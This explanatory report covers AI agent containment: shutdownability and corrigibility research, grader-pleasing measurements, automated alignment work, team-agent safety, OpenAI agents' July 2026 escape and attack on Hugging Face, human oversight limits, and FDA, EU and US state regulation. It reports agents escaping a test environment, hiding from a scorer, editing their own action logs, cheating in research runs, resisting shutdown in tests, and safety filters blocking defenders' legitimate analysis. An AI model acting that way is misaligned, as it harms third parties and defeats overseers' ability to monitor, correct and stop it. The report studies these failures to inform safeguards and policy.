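*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested the training method on agents that collected coins on grids of up to five squares by five, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. Agents earned less reward when they repeated a shutdown time they had already chosen, and they couldn't remember their earlier choices, so the best policy was to choose the time at random and then collect as much as possible before shutdown. On unfamiliar grids the agents scored about 0.75 for randomness, where 1 is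 an even split. They scored 11% to 18% higher than conventionally trained agents on the share they collected of the coins available before shutdown. A language model given multiple-choice versions of the task scored 0.96 for randomness and the maximum for coins. Training can therefore produce the pattern, but choosing among five written answers about coins is much simpler than running a company's computers.

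This scoring leaves out a drawback of the method. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that even if a longer life would let the agent collect far more coins, it still chooses the shorter one half the time, and there is no limit to how many coins it can lose this way. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent trained to maximise them would prefer longer lives. Thornley answers that agents in the wider world will always face some chance of each length of life, and can then still invest, giving up $1 now for $3 later. Even so, such an agent apparently wouldn't spend a minute renewing a server lease that ends at 2 a.m., although its owner would want the job finished.

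### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores, in descending order of weight: deference to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval and leaves the off switch working. In the off-switch example, a robot certain that U is +10 would still wait for a human who wrongly stops it one time in ten, because deferring counts for more than the one point it would gain on average by bypassing her. Learning more about U would not change its choice. Nayebi's approach comes closest to answering the problem of fully updated deference, and it does so by no longer basing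 obedience on the human's interests.

Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do harm on balance. To guarantee a net benefit, he has to assume that a human overseer will switch the agent off whenever continuing is expected to be worse than stopping.

The guarantee is much weaker over many steps. Nayebi allows for scores that the agent has learned imperfectly, and proves a limit on the chance that it ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. But the theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2*B*γ/(1 − γ), where *B* is the largest reward possible in one step and γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. As Nayebi defines the margins, the smallest is always less than a quarter of *B*, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Even at γ = 1/10, the limit on the chance of failure grows about tenfold with each extra step,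 so for an agent that works for days it soon exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

Successors keep the five values only if developers hard-wire them into every new copy. If an attacker overwrites them, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, though people can still check its behaviour over a limited number of steps. Nayebi considers the remaining problem an ordinary one: getting good data and making the learned scores work in new situations. It is still a large problem, because further training, even on harmless material, can weaken safe behaviour. Developers would probably have to freeze the part that scores deference and keep it where the agent can't retrain it.

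### Would a well-trained agent resist at all?

Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as this work implies. He argues that the theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, and that a request gives it new reasons to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up, but drops them when he asks. A request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that gives some weight to human wishes has a further reason to comply. Concluding that an agent would carry on into a catastrophe after an urgent warning requires assuming that it cares very little about people, which is a much stronger claim than that its training was imperfect.

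He also criticises a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in unfamiliar situations. The result assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, including goals that apply strangely in new situations. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one, but current models generalise better than that. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that earlier theorems about what agents would do under most possible goals reveal little about what a particular agent will do.

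Some models have acted against shutdown instructions in tests. Cullen and colleagues count this as early support for the theory, but Thorstad attributes it largely to instructions that were unclear or gave no reason.

Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that a typical trained model will resist. But his argument depends on the agent giving weight to human wishes when someone asks it to stop. An agent's behaviour on release is weak evidence that it will still do so once it has been learning on the job, as Shao and colleagues' refund agent had. A business could check this fairly cheaply by repeating its shutdown tests on the agent with its saved notes and any later fine-tuning, as well as on the model the developer shipped.

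## How well do safeguards and oversight work on today's agents?

An off switch is useful only if somebody notices that an agent needs stopping. Developers train models to behave well so that agents rarely need stopping, and some also leave dangerous material out of the training data. They then limit what the finished agent can access and have people or other programs monitor it. In 2026, researchers measured how well several of these protections work, and an incident at OpenAI showed what can happen when several are weak at once.

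### Training good conduct

Developers start from written principles about how a model should behave, such as the document Anthropic calls its constitution. In reward training, people or another AI model score the model's answers against the principles. The finished model tends to behave as the principles describe, but it doesn't contain them as rules it has to obey, so the developer has to test how strong that tendency is.

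Safety training can work very well. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it began saving strategies from its work. Developers may also be able to strengthen this training cheaply, at least against faults they know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults that existing tests can detect, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, got a score and tried again.

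Each method was scored by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. Raising a model's test result from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores. That mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so training the model for only one test was useless. A separate program rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

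The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced safety researchers had also submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because each human idea was tried once, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a developer can afford many more attempts by agents.

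In follow-up runs on the tendency to agree with mistaken users, the full system closed 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another, so most of the fault remained.

Another of the team's experiments offers evidence on whether a weaker system can correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable (158 to 156 on a general index). With about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. Because the two models were so close in capability, the result is little evidence of whether a system could correct a much stronger one.

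The agents doing this research also needed oversight. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the program reviewing it. The team excluded all 39 attempts, but the monitor may have missed others, and these agents weren't trying very hard to hide their cheating.

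The method also depends on having a test for the fault. Some faults have no test because nobody has seen them yet, and others are hard for people to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that safety research done by AI could look convincing but contain a critical error that neither people nor agents spot, leaving developers wrongly confident. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their improvements survive long reward training on other tasks. Developers would want to know this before relying on the improvements, because safe behaviour can weaken even during harmless training.

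### Models that learn to please the grader

During reward training, a grader, usually automated, scores what the model does. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model whose goal is to do what they intend will behave identically to one whose goal is to do whatever earns a high score, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that taught skills but included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the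 other's, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. None of the documents described how an AI behaves, so the copies couldn't just imitate what was in them.

Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. With a late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 9% of the time. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on.

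To test the method, the researchers trained three models to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each model was trained to please. The main limitation is that the o3 versions had no safety training, so the 87% figure doesn't describe a publicly available product. The researchers also measured the effect mostly on coding tasks, where they expected it to be strongest.

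Højmark and colleagues give a reason to doubt that safety training would remove the tendency to please graders. If a grader-pleasing model correctly guesses what the safety graders want, it will get full marks, so the training has nothing to correct. Like emergent misalignment, the tendency was unplanned. It seems to be a by-product of rewarding results, and it makes a good score on a safety test weaker evidence than it looks, particularly if the model can tell it is being tested.

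### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to leave a dangerous skill out of a model, so that safety doesn't depend on the model refusing harmful requests. This is most attractive for models whose weights anyone can download. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, explains that once the weights have spread, the developer has little power to restrict access, monitor use or update the safeguards.

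In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from both the training text and the practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. British and American government testers had found that the built-in safeguards of its earlier model, Kimi K3, didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

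*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's test of how well models exploit real software flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

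This is probably because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing or repairing one. Moonshot could delete material about attacks, but removing the model's understanding of how programs go wrong would ruin the product. Removal may work better when the danger comes from specific facts that ordinary users never need. Even then, anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing material back in.

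Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability, which is more modest than making the model harmless. By Moonshot's own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored higher, at 85.7%. A company can meet this standard with every release while freely available models keep getting better at hacking, because the standard rises whenever a competitor releases a more capable model.

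### Good conduct in a team

Developers mostly train and test agents for good conduct one at a time, but businesses increasingly use agents in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single Claude agent with a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers, on the same job. The job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal.

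The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers tested them on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant catching at least 27 of those cases, which would cost at least $108,000 for treatment and $36,500 for discharging everyone else, an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide how much safety to give up to reduce costs.

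Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for two less capable ones. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, when the agents built a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against gaining page views. Testing a model alone, or testing a team of its copies on a different job, therefore reveals little about how the team will behave.

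On the sepsis job, most of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered less often that it was sending sick people home. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. The single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues took these three behaviours into account. The explanation fitted the news recommender less well, and held consistently for only one model there.

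Most of the agents were writing the one part of the program they had been assigned, which is usually what an employer wants. An agent that rewrites files outside its task is itself a containment problem.

Group chats, mutual reviews and even reviews focused on safety didn't reliably close the safety gap between teams of agents and a single agent. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and named one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought most teams close to or above the single agent's level of safety. It also gives one agent much wider access than its own share of the programming requires, which is in tension with the principle of least privilege. The study used only Claude models, so other companies' agents may need something different.

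### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release could exploit software flaws. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* reports that the company had loosened the safeguards that normally block hacking to see the models' full abilities. It also hadn't applied the monitoring it uses for released products, according to IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Safety therefore depended heavily on a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

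The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. At first people thought that one or two agents were responsible. Two independent safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

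The agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that it wouldn't mark them as cheats, and some altered the records of their own actions. Early accounts were slightly wrong to say they were looking for the test answers, because by then they had a way to produce an answer to any task. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage. The agents' behavior looks a lot like the grader-pleasing that Højmark and colleagues measured in the laboratory, though here it led agents to attack another company.

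OpenAI's training had probably encouraged the agents' behavior. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, models sometimes received a reward after using unintended methods. One agent was rewarded for success after copying an answer it was supposed to work out. The research model, which did most of the damage, was trained to be "highly persistent and diligent", according to CyberScoop, and to collaborate with other agents. It also had a lot of time and computing power to spend on tasks that may have been impossible. The hardest 22% of the tasks accounted for 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board. A developer could act on that finding fairly easily by letting agents report that a task can't be done and rewarding them when they are right.

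OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another of OpenAI's tools flagged unusual activity, and a day later the company found that the intruders were its own agents. It publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

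OpenAI could have ended the test at any point in those weeks. The July failure fits Wiener's warning about switches, because nobody at OpenAI yet knew that the agents were attacking another company. The June failure was different, because the tool worked but people misjudged what it had found.

The known damage was limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models. The agents also got into OpenAI's systems and read credentials stored there, including some for its security monitoring.

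Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that leading models' safety filters blocked Hugging Face when it asked them to help analyse the attack. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers. The defenders faced stricter safeguards than the attackers, who were working with loosened ones. A filter that judges a request by its subject will often treat studying malicious software and writing it alike, since both involve similar material.

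Experts disagreed about whether the agents had "gone rogue". The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American that they hadn't, because they did what they were asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even without malicious goals. Their views are closer than they seem, and neither is reassuring for anyone who had relied on the test environment.

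It is harder to say what the incident shows about outside limits in general. Joshua Saxe and Stephen Casper, two of the experts Scientific American interviewed, thought OpenAI should have separated the test from the internet more thoroughly. On that view, a stronger limit might have held. Cotra thinks that securing test environments will not keep working on its own, because the agents will be much more capable in six months and will keep looking for holes if their motives are the same. Both views can be right. A computer with no outside connections is still a strong barrier, but a business can't use one if it wants an agent to answer email or update a website. The limits on such an agent have to allow some actions, so its motives matter a good deal.

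OpenAI has since restricted network access in its tests and isolated risky projects. It monitors the agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely, and it now assesses an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately. According to Forlini, the company says it has also introduced faster ways to detect and stop potentially unsafe tests.

Agents from other developers have escaped too. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents within weeks, and Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 left a test environment to look up a test's answers online. Because four developers were affected, carelessness at one company can't fully explain the escapes.

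### Can people keep up?

The staff who let the test continue in June had to judge a machine's behaviour from limited information, and people are often bad at this. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automatic system more than the evidence justifies. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students watched instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with an automatic aid that flagged events. When the aid missed an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the instruments contradicted the aid's instructions, students followed the instructions about 65% of the time.

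Experts do better, but still not well enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
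|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still wrong more often than right. An employee who approves an agent's actions is in a similar position, because the agent is usually right and each correct action makes the next one easier to approve without checking. Her accuracy across all cases could be excellent even if she missed most of the agent's errors. A business can measure how many errors she catches by inserting a few deliberate mistakes.

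Agents can produce messages faster than people can carefully review them. Reading the 70,000 messages between OpenAI's agents at 30 seconds each would take one person about 73 eight-hour days. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't think it deceived them, but Cotra told Axios that they had no way to confirm this.

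In war, a reviewer's mistake can't be reversed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, during the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

Many people can review targets in parallel, so the figure doesn't mean that each target got only 86 seconds of consideration. Seven reviewers working at any one time can give 1,000 targets a day ten minutes each, and 42 can give them an hour each. Careful review at this pace is therefore possible, but only if the organisation pays for the staff and gives them information that the system didn't supply. The arithmetic doesn't show whether American forces did either.

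One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

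Until it does, outsiders can't count Minab as a case of automation bias. If outdated intelligence was the main cause, the strike would point to a different weakness in human approval. Even a careful reviewer will approve a mistaken recommendation if she checks it against the same outdated records the machine used.

### When layers fail together

Defence in depth is supposed to make up for the weakness of each protection. Suppose that each of three layers misses 10% of an agent's harmful actions. If their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer makes a miss by the others no more likely, the share that gets past all three is

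0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If the same actions get past every layer, all three together still miss 10%, and the second and third add nothing.

Real systems usually fall somewhere between these cases, and even a small overlap in what the layers miss can greatly increase the combined miss rate. If 2% of harmful actions have some feature that defeats every layer, the combined miss rate is at least 2%, twenty times the rate for independent layers. Making the layers better at catching other harmful actions won't bring it below 2%.

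A safeguard that misses only 0.1% of attempts still has about a 50% chance of missing at least one if 700 agents each make one independent attempt. Agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI's did, can raise that chance.

In the Hugging Face incident, the layers of protection were not independent. Because OpenAI treated internal tests differently from released products, the models ran with both weakened refusals and less monitoring. The agents also had access to credentials for the monitoring system, so the same break-in that defeated the isolation could have weakened the monitoring. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, and a human reviewer who reads only the agent's own summary depends on the agent's honesty.

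Srinivasan and colleagues' remedy for teams of agents is more encouraging. Naming a safety lead made the agents test the program more and fix more of the problems they found. Writing down the safety requirements had almost no effect on testing, but seems to have made the agents more cautious from the start. The two measures worked better together than either did alone, probably because they helped in different ways.

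None of this adds up to guaranteed containment of an agent that has broad access, because each layer misses something.

The protections reduce risk, but risk-limited containment also requires knowing how much risk remains. British banks can state their fraud losses to a hundredth of a percentage point because they count payments and customers report thefts. Chen and colleagues' count of 39 cheats in 1,601 attempts is the same kind of figure for one research project. Developers would need to publish the number of runs and failures for agents at work, along with an estimate of the failures their monitors miss. Without these figures, a regulator can ask for a limit on risk but can't check whether a company is under it.

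Timely correction only partly worked. It took 23 days from the June alert to discover that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, and Hobbhahn thought the company was lucky that the agents had broken into another AI company and not harmed ordinary people. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI now intends to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, which would be a huge improvement if staff then stop the test. That would be fast enough to limit the theft of data from a server, but by then a payment may have left the bank, and a missile will have landed. When the harm can't be undone, the check has to come before the action, which slows the agent down and makes it less useful.

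## What can the law require of a system that keeps changing?

Most product law depends on a test before sale. A car maker shows that the brakes work, a regulator accepts the evidence, and the car goes on the road. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023), published by the research group AI Impacts, argues that many proposals for regulating AI copy this pattern, and that this approach alone can't prevent the major risks from advanced AI.

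Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Korzekwa's best example is a simulation of evolution by the researcher Charles Ofria, who wanted to keep his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation he measured the organism's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The rates held steady at first and then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. The test removed fast organisms unless they happened to be slow during tests, so those organisms multiplied without any intention of deceiving anyone. Using a safety test to decide which models a company releases could have a similar effect.

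Korzekwa also pointed out that an AI can do harm before anyone releases it, whereas a faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road. That 2023 prediction came true in July 2026, when agents taking part in an internal test attacked Hugging Face. Most of the damage came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that applies only after release would never have covered it.

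He conceded that product-safety rules may still be useful alongside other rules. Existing product law also goes beyond a single test before sale, and American medical device regulators already have a procedure for devices that change after approval.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before significantly changing a device the agency has cleared or approved. For software that engineers retrain every few months, that would mean constant applications or, more likely, leaving an outdated version in use. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains how a manufacturer can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA approves the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.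 The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) thought these plans would be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025.

A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and making them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells a program that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays and alerts the radiologist. It wants to go on retraining the program with data from new hospitals, so it writes this plan:

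1. Planned modifications: twice a year, the company may retrain the program on X-rays from new hospitals, including X-rays from portable machines. The program's task stays the same.
2. Protocol: the company tests each new version on 2,000 X-rays that it never uses for training. The program must find at least 90% of collapsed lungs overall and at least 87% with each type of machine, without raising more false alarms than before. Otherwise the old version stays in use.
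3. Impact assessment: the company explains what could go wrong, for example that data from a hospital with unusually sick patients could make the program too quick to raise the alarm, and how its tests would reveal this.

Of the 2,000 test X-rays, 400 show a collapsed lung, 300 of them from fixed machines and 100 from portable ones. After retraining, the program finds 288 of the 300 and 84 of the 100. That is 372 out of 400, or 93%, well above the overall minimum. But it finds only 84% of the cases from portable machines, so the company can't release the new version. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so checking only the overall rate would have missed a failure among the people who most needed the alert.

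| Change | Does the company need fresh approval? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on X-rays from a new hospital, with every test passed | No |
| Releasing a version that failed one of the tests | The plan doesn't permit it |
| Retraining by a method that isn't in the plan | Yes, if the change is significant |
| Using the program on children | Yes, because the FDA cleared it for adults |
| Looking for pneumonia as well | Yes, because this is a new purpose |
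| Sending out results that no radiologist has read | Yes, because the program now has a different role |

This procedure deals well with the problem that Harari's comparison with drugs left open. The company repeats the test after every change, so the evidence always describes the current version of the program. The procedure is also the legal counterpart of Gumbau Mezquita's concession that a proof can still hold after a system modifies itself, if the system may change only in a few permitted ways.

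Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose agent. Radiologists can usually agree on whether a lung has collapsed, but nobody has a set of 2,000 tasks, with agreed right answers, that covers everything an agent with a web browser might do. The changes also come too quickly for infrequent tests. Shao and colleagues' refund agent went wrong within ten conversations, so a test twice a year could have missed the problem for months. A regulator could still require a plan for the risky part of the job. For instance, a shop's plan might let the assistant's saved notes change how it talks to customers while the payment software keeps enforcing the refund limit.

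### Europe's rules for systems that learn

The European Union's AI Act covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so it also applies to models that don't change after release. Its most detailed rules apply to high-risk systems, those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and safety components in transport.

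Article 15 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs become the data for later learning. Suppose a bank's program learns from which borrowers repay their loans, and begins by rejecting nearly everyone from one town. Hardly anyone there gets the chance to repay, so the program collects almost no evidence that it was wrong. The bank could break this loop by lending to a small random sample of the people its program rejects.

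Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". It exempts changes to a learning system if the provider, usually the company that developed the system, set them out in the original assessment. This is much like the FDA's change plan, but for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider carries out the assessment itself. No outsider has to agree in advance that the planned changes are safe, so the European version is a considerably weaker check on a careless company.

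Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. This includes being able to understand a system's limits, override its output and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. Even if a law ensures that there is a stop button and a trained person to use it, it can't ensure that the person will notice when to press it.

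As of December 2026, none of these three articles applies yet. An amending law of 29 May 2026 postponed them, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

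Other parts of the Act do apply. Bans on practices such as social scoring have been in force since February 2025, and a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. The most important rules in force for containment are those for general-purpose models, which most agents run on.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that figure as posing one. Developers must test these models, including by simulating attacks on them, reduce the risks the tests reveal, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever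 is higher.

A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. It requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company must normally update the safety report for its most capable models on the European market at least every six months. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, six months brings roughly as much progress as a year did at the old rate. Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following an official standard would, because only a standard creates a presumption that the company has complied. By October, the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

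### What three American states require

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but three states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from January 2027, and Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the three laws, which all apply to "frontier" models, trained with more than 10^26 operations, and place most of their duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state.

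| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

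The penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer that must comply in full, and a far smaller share for the market leaders. A public court case over safety may hurt a company more than the fine.

These laws also cover changes to a model. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that a developer in California must publish a new transparency report before or when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that California and New York impose obligations only on developers, and most of the changes that worried researchers in earlier experiments happened after release, while customers were using the systems. A business that gives its agent a memory, or leaves training tools where the agent can use them, has no duty under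 either law to test what happens next.

Critics of SB 53 mostly complain that it relies on companies' promises. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", but that reducing catastrophic risk would require demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow what they have published, and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its Attorney General.

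*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a way of gathering evidence. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench methods that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to disclose what they do gives lawmakers better evidence for the next law. This is a sensible start, provided that the reports reach the state when something goes wrong, which they didn't in July 2026.

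### After Hugging Face

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California emergency office that receives incident reports, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had been killed or injured, and SB 53 defines an event as "catastrophic" only if it kills or injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

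Legislators chose this narrow scope. An early version of the bill covered more, but later amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. This leaves out most near misses. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes and each shows how a crash could happen. An agent that escapes and does little damage provides the same sort of evidence, and it is probably the best evidence regulators will get before a worse escape.

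KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason: the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is open to question. The statute counts a model's deceiving its developer to get around monitoring as an incident, except in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and some agents altered the records of their own actions without being asked to. The statute also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the state could have found that the episode didn't show one, so the result might have been the same.

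Some duties did apply to models that OpenAI used only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer in California must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI mentioned the danger in its summaries. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

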